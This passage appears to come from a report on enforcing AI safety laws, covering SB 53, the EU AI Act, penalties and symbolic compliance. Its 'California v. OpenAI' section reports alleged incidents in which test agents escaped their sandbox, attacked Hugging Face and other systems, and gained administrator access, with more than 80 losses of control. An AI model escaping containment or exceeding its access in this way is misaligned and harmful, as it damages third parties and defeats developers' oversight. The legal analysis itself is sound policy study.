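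One of the first alleged breaches turned on this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI treated the wording as ambiguous, and the dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough to need the extra measures. The Midas Project answered that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for working autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. (California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November concerns a different incident.)

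A company shouldn't gain from writing an unclear safety framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could apply the same principle to safety frameworks. This would give developers a reason to write precisely.

Companies can also weaken clear promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy and dropped a central pledge to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while less careful competitors carried on. That argument has some force, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, every framework gets weaker. A legal minimum that applies to all developers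 would remove this reason for weakening their commitments below that level.

California's law does little to stop a company from loosening its own rules. The company has to publish and justify a material change within 30 days of making it, but nobody has to approve the change. Read literally, the law might let a company loosen a rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old rule would have blocked, and publish the new rule weeks later. A court might well hold the company to the old rule, since that was still the published version. Requiring notice before a weaker rule takes effect would remove this uncertainty.

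Self-written rules are therefore best defended as a starting point, with outsiders checking more over time. According to Terms.Law, SB 315, a newer state measure backed by Anthropic and OpenAI, would add third-party audits from January 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises, but someone still has to decide whether those promises were good enough, and neither California nor New York clearly gives that job to anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that how California fills in the details could matter well beyond the state.

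### Federal attempts to override state laws

All of this depends on the states keeping their power to regulate AI. A federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state laws on the same subject. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the US Constitution. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, although an order can direct federal agencies to challenge it.

Congress has repeatedly considered pre-empting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main federal bills would have overridden stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's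 politically acceptable".

The Trump administration has meanwhile gone to court over state AI laws. An executive order in December 2025 set up a process for discouraging and challenging them, and on 9 January 2026 the attorney general created a task force for the lawsuits in a memo published as the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The administration's reasoning was that 50 different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. That concern is fair for hiring or lending software, which thousands of small companies sell, but much weaker for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties are nearly identical and fall on a few very large companies.

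The administration first targeted Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit in April, apparently the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to the law firm Proskauer. The department argued that Colorado's original law violated equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't deal with discrimination. A developer could still claim that being made to publish a framework violates its freedom of speech.

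The order hasn't stopped states from legislating. Connecticut, for instance, passed a law in May 2026 that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers (Faegre Drinker, 2026). As of early December, neither Congress nor a court appears to have overridden SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Both laws also include a milder way to avoid duplication. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict, the state can let developers comply with those instead.

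## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

Most AI laws leave the first compliance check to the developer. They differ in who else may check, how much information those checkers can see, and how they punish breaches.

### Who checks, and what they can see

| Check | Who does it | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer | Everything | The developer wants to pass |
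| Outside conformity assessment | An approved testing body that the developer pays | Technical documents, procedures, data | The body wants repeat business |
| Audit | An independent firm | Whatever the law or contract allows | The audit may leave out the real risk |
| Demand for documents | A regulator or prosecutor | Whatever the company hands over | The official has to know what to ask for |
| Incident report | The developer | Only what the developer writes | The developer decides what counts as an incident |

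Before a high-risk AI system is sold in the EU, it must undergo a conformity assessment to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the developer carries out the assessment itself, and no outsider has to review it before the sale. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, would confirm that its quality management system meets Article 17, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and check that it designs and monitors the product as the documentation describes. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool.

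Some systems need a notified body, which is a testing organisation that a national authority has approved. Article 43 sorts them as follows:

| High-risk system | Does it need an outside body? |
|---|---|
| Listed biometric uses, such as identifying people in a crowd or reading their emotions | Yes, unless the developer fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications |
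| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and ranking emergency calls | No |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The product's own law decides. A manufacturer that may normally skip the outside check by following standards can do so only if they also cover the AI Act's requirements |

The delay in standards has a protective side effect for listed biometric systems. Because the EU has not yet cited any standard for the product requirements in Articles 9 to 15, every developer of such a system would need an outside check if the high-risk rules applied today. Once the EU cites the standards, developers that follow them can choose to assess themselves.

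Lawmakers explained in the recitals that they restricted the role of product certifiers at first because certifiers had limited experience of AI. An inexperienced certifier could add cost and false confidence. But the restriction means that software for ranking emergency calls can go on sale with only its maker's assurance that it complies.

Notified bodies can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run their own, and as a last resort get access to the model itself. But they may not look hard enough. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German body TÜV Rheinland, which visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or the implants. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to inspect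 devices or business records or to make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules. EU law on medical devices now requires unannounced audits. The AI Act requires periodic audits of developers that use a notified body but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

### Auditors, document demands and incident reports

California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it doesn't assign anyone to check that they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement therefore depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi calls the law's approach "trust but verify", and accepts that California still has to strengthen verification.

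California's SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, with rules on their expertise, methods and independence, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. California Assembly staff described the verification organisations as "super-auditors" who could judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance.

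Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. The software industry group BSA objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers. The objection is sound, even though industry groups often oppose audits for their own reasons. If the state approves both a lenient verifier and a strict one, a developer free to choose will be tempted by the lenient one.

Without an auditor, outsiders have to work from what the company publishes. In its framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI says it will give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under a different internal framework,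 which the watchdog says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. Outsiders can see that the published reports contain no tiers, but they would need access to OpenAI's files to find out whether it assigned them privately.

Under the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and data, and its source code if they can't otherwise determine whether it complies. They will also be able to check a developer's claim that its product is exempt from the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and test the model since August 2026. Giving authorities incomplete or misleading answers is a separate offence.

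Incident reports take less work for everyone, because the company writing them knows what went wrong. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, ten if somebody has died, and two if it has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Such deadlines are useful only if the definition of an incident is wide enough. In July 2026, California discovered that SB 53's definition may have been too narrow.

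### What a breach costs

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | National authorities; the Commission for general-purpose models | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority | $1 million per violation | $20,000 per violation |
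| Other sanctions | Orders to fix, withdraw or recall a product | The penalty clause provides only for money | Court orders |
| Time to fix a breach first | The authority sets a deadline for a non-compliant product | None in the penalty clause | Normally 60 days, until 2030 |

The EU's limit is the higher of the two figures, or the lower one for small companies. The SB 53 figure comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

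Colorado's fine could be the largest of the three, though it looks trivial beside the others, because the state enforces its AI law through its consumer protection act, which counts a separate violation for each consumer. If a lender failed to explain its decisions to 10,000 rejected applicants, the theoretical maximum would be $200 million. In practice, the period for fixing violations matters more. A lender that ignores the law until the attorney general writes to it will probably pay nothing if it then sends the missing explanations within 60 days.

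The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender compares the gain from breaking the law with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. Suppose a European company can save €1 million by skipping the bias tests and paperwork for its hiring tool. It expects a fine of €5 million if an authority finds out, and thinks the chance of that is 10%:

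expected penalty = 0.10 × €5 million = €0.5 million

The company can expect to gain €0.5 million by breaking the law. To remove that gain, the authority would have to double either the fine or the chance of catching the company. If one fine in four is overturned on appeal, the expected penalty falls to €375,000.

Now suppose the authority also takes the tool off the market until the company has tested it, which costs the company €8 million in lost sales. Without the appeals, the expected loss rises to 0.10 × €13 million, or €1.3 million, and complying becomes the cheaper option. Orders to withdraw a product can therefore deter companies that regard fines as a business expense.

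The same calculation is discouraging for SB 53. A safety test that a developer has promised in its framework might cost $3 million. The penalty for skipping it once would be at most $1 million, so a company that cared only about penalties would skip the test even if it was certain to be caught. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis of the amendments that reduced it. At that level, a 30% chance of the maximum fine would have cancelled the saving.

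Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their own staff, and many would run the test because they want to know the result. The calculation is most useful for the careless minority. It also explains why a law with large fines but no inspectors may achieve little. New York City's weak enforcement of its hiring law shows how small the chance of being caught can be.

### What became of two earlier fines

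In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The Garante had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, failed to report a data breach, and had no proper way to keep young children off the service. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period concerned. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine.

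The Garante had more success with an earlier order. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. The service came back about four weeks later with an age check for Italian users, clearer information about data, and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The fine came 20 months after the service returned and was overturned on appeal.

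The second case involves Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from billions of photographs it collected online. The Dutch data protection authority announced a €30.5 million fine against Clearview in September 2024. The company didn't file an objection, so it lost its right to appeal and the fine became final. But it said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

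Britain's regulator fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that Clearview served only foreign law enforcement and was outside the regulator's jurisdiction. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. By then, the judges had settled only whether the regulator had the power to act.

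Both cases concern data protection because authorities could use that law before any AI statute applied. A fine under the AI Act could fail in the same ways. Authorities will struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff, money or customers in Europe, which is one reason the Act requires foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU.

### California v. OpenAI

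In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack, so the main dispute is over who was at fault and whether the company broke the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC (the company's commercial arm), and up to 100 unnamed parties whom the state can identify later. The allegations below come from his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has ruled on them.

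The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and often behaved destructively or deceptively. According to the complaint, OpenAI still removed safeguards during its experiments and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta's office blames a culture that puts growth and speed above safety, and argues that this made the attack foreseeable.

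OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state also alleges that these assurances were misleading and that the company didn't follow its own internal policies.

Finally, the state alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out attacks similar to July's on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

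If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, more than 50 losses of control were unknown to the public. That isn't automatically illegal, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their incidents. The gap would help the state's case mainly if OpenAI's statements led people to believe there were only 27. It is also unclear how serious the others were, since an agent that visited a website it shouldn't have and an agent that broke into a database could each count as one incident.

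The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, as quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. He said the company takes misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In an August report, OpenAI had already promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. If other laboratories have had similar failures, that is a good argument for rules that cover all of them, but it doesn't answer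 the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions.

### The two laws behind the lawsuit

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither the title page nor the opening allegations cite SB 53, but it could still apply indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and California courts let plaintiffs prove that a practice was unlawful by showing that it breached another statute. The alleged failure to follow internal policies would fit that approach only if the policies were part of the published framework that SB 53 makes binding.

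One likely reason for relying on older law is that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to a model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The state would still have had to show first that the exclusion did not apply, and then that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

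SB 53's penalty clause lets the attorney general recover money, but the two older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which is what the state most needs if the danger is continuing. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends largely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 combined. If the court instead counts each Californian who received a misleading assurance, and a million did, the maximum would be $5 billion. Judges have discretion over both the count and the amount. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson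 & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

The nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. OpenAI could argue that the July attack harmed only one company. Hugging Face says the agents reached five customer datasets but didn't affect its other customer-facing models or datasets. The state answers that the testing endangers any computer connected to the internet.

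Courts have disagreed about how much nuisance law covers. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. Four years later, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. California's precedent helps Bonta, though a laboratory's private experiments are very different from promoting house paint.

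### How general law fills gaps in AI statutes

Legislators writing an AI law have to guess which harms will occur. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, and its drafters narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They could easily overlook a cyberattack that hurt nobody. General laws against deception and nuisance don't depend on a list of AI incidents, a revenue threshold or a number of computing operations, so they can cover conduct that the AI statute's drafters didn't foresee.

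Other states have taken the same approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm from ChatGPT, including to children. According to PPC Land (2026), the state sued under consumer protection, nuisance, negligence and product liability law, named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. After the July attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

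A lawsuit can also uncover information. California apparently got the figure of 80 incidents by investigating, not through the reports that SB 53 requires. The next stage of the case could give the state access to internal messages and test records that OpenAI has never had to publish.

General law is a poor substitute for a statute in other ways. It works slowly, and after the harm. A judge with no special knowledge of AI will have to decide what safeguards were adequate. An order against OpenAI will bind only OpenAI, so other laboratories will have to guess whether the judge's answer applies to them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that California could have started work on compulsory audits and measures against loss of control if the governor had not vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An auditor could have asked about OpenAI's test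 environment before July, though nobody can know whether the auditor would have caught the fault in it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### When procedures stand in for results

Even a well-funded authority can end up checking the wrong thing. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, first in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) and later in the book *Working Law* (2016). Her account has four steps:

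1. The law forbids discrimination but doesn't specify what an employer must do to comply.
2. Employers create things that look like compliance, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy and a complaints procedure. Some of these work and some don't.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend them to other employers until every respectable company has them.
4. Judges, who see these procedures everywhere, begin to treat them as evidence that an employer doesn't discriminate, without asking whether they work.

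Employers end up largely defining what the law requires of them. Edelman called procedures of this kind "symbolic structures". This can happen without bad faith, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe in a complaints procedure that employees are afraid to use. In a 2011 study of federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges had become more likely to defer to such structures over time.

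AI law meets every condition in this account. Its duties are vague, companies write many of the procedures, and a growing industry sells help with compliance. The last step, deference, also comes sooner in AI law. American judges came to defer over decades, but EU authorities must presume that a developer complies if it follows a harmonised standard, and a developer in Texas can qualify for a defence partly by following a risk framework. The presumption does little harm if the standard contains a real test, but if the standard lets the developer choose its own acceptable risk, an authority could end up approving a dangerous product because its documentation is well organised.

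Not all procedures are symbolic, though. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the result did the most to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while training managers about bias did the least. The study wasn't an experiment, but it suggests checking whether a developer's procedure gives somebody both a target and the power to meet it.

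The other reply to Edelman is that records make later enforcement possible, even if the company created them only for show. A company that writes down a limit of 0.5% and then sells a product it measured at 0.7% has given a prosecutor most of the evidence needed to prove a case. California is using OpenAI's own assurances and policies against it, and the allegation of more than 80 incidents rests on what the company told investigators.

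Enforcement based on laboratories' own records depends on somebody reading them, and it can discourage laboratories from keeping them. A laboratory that logs every loss of control can give a prosecutor evidence of 80 incidents, while one that logs nothing can truthfully report that it knows of none. If the law punishes only the laboratory with the log, its competitors will learn to keep fewer records. Legislatures can reduce this problem by making the log compulsory, punishing missing records more heavily than failures that were honestly recorded, and giving credit to companies that report their own failures.

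Authorities can test the product as well as check the paperwork. An inspector could run the patient-notes tool on 500 notes that the company had never seen and count the allergies it missed. Five hundred notes are too few to confirm a miss rate of 0.5%, but enough to detect one of 5%.
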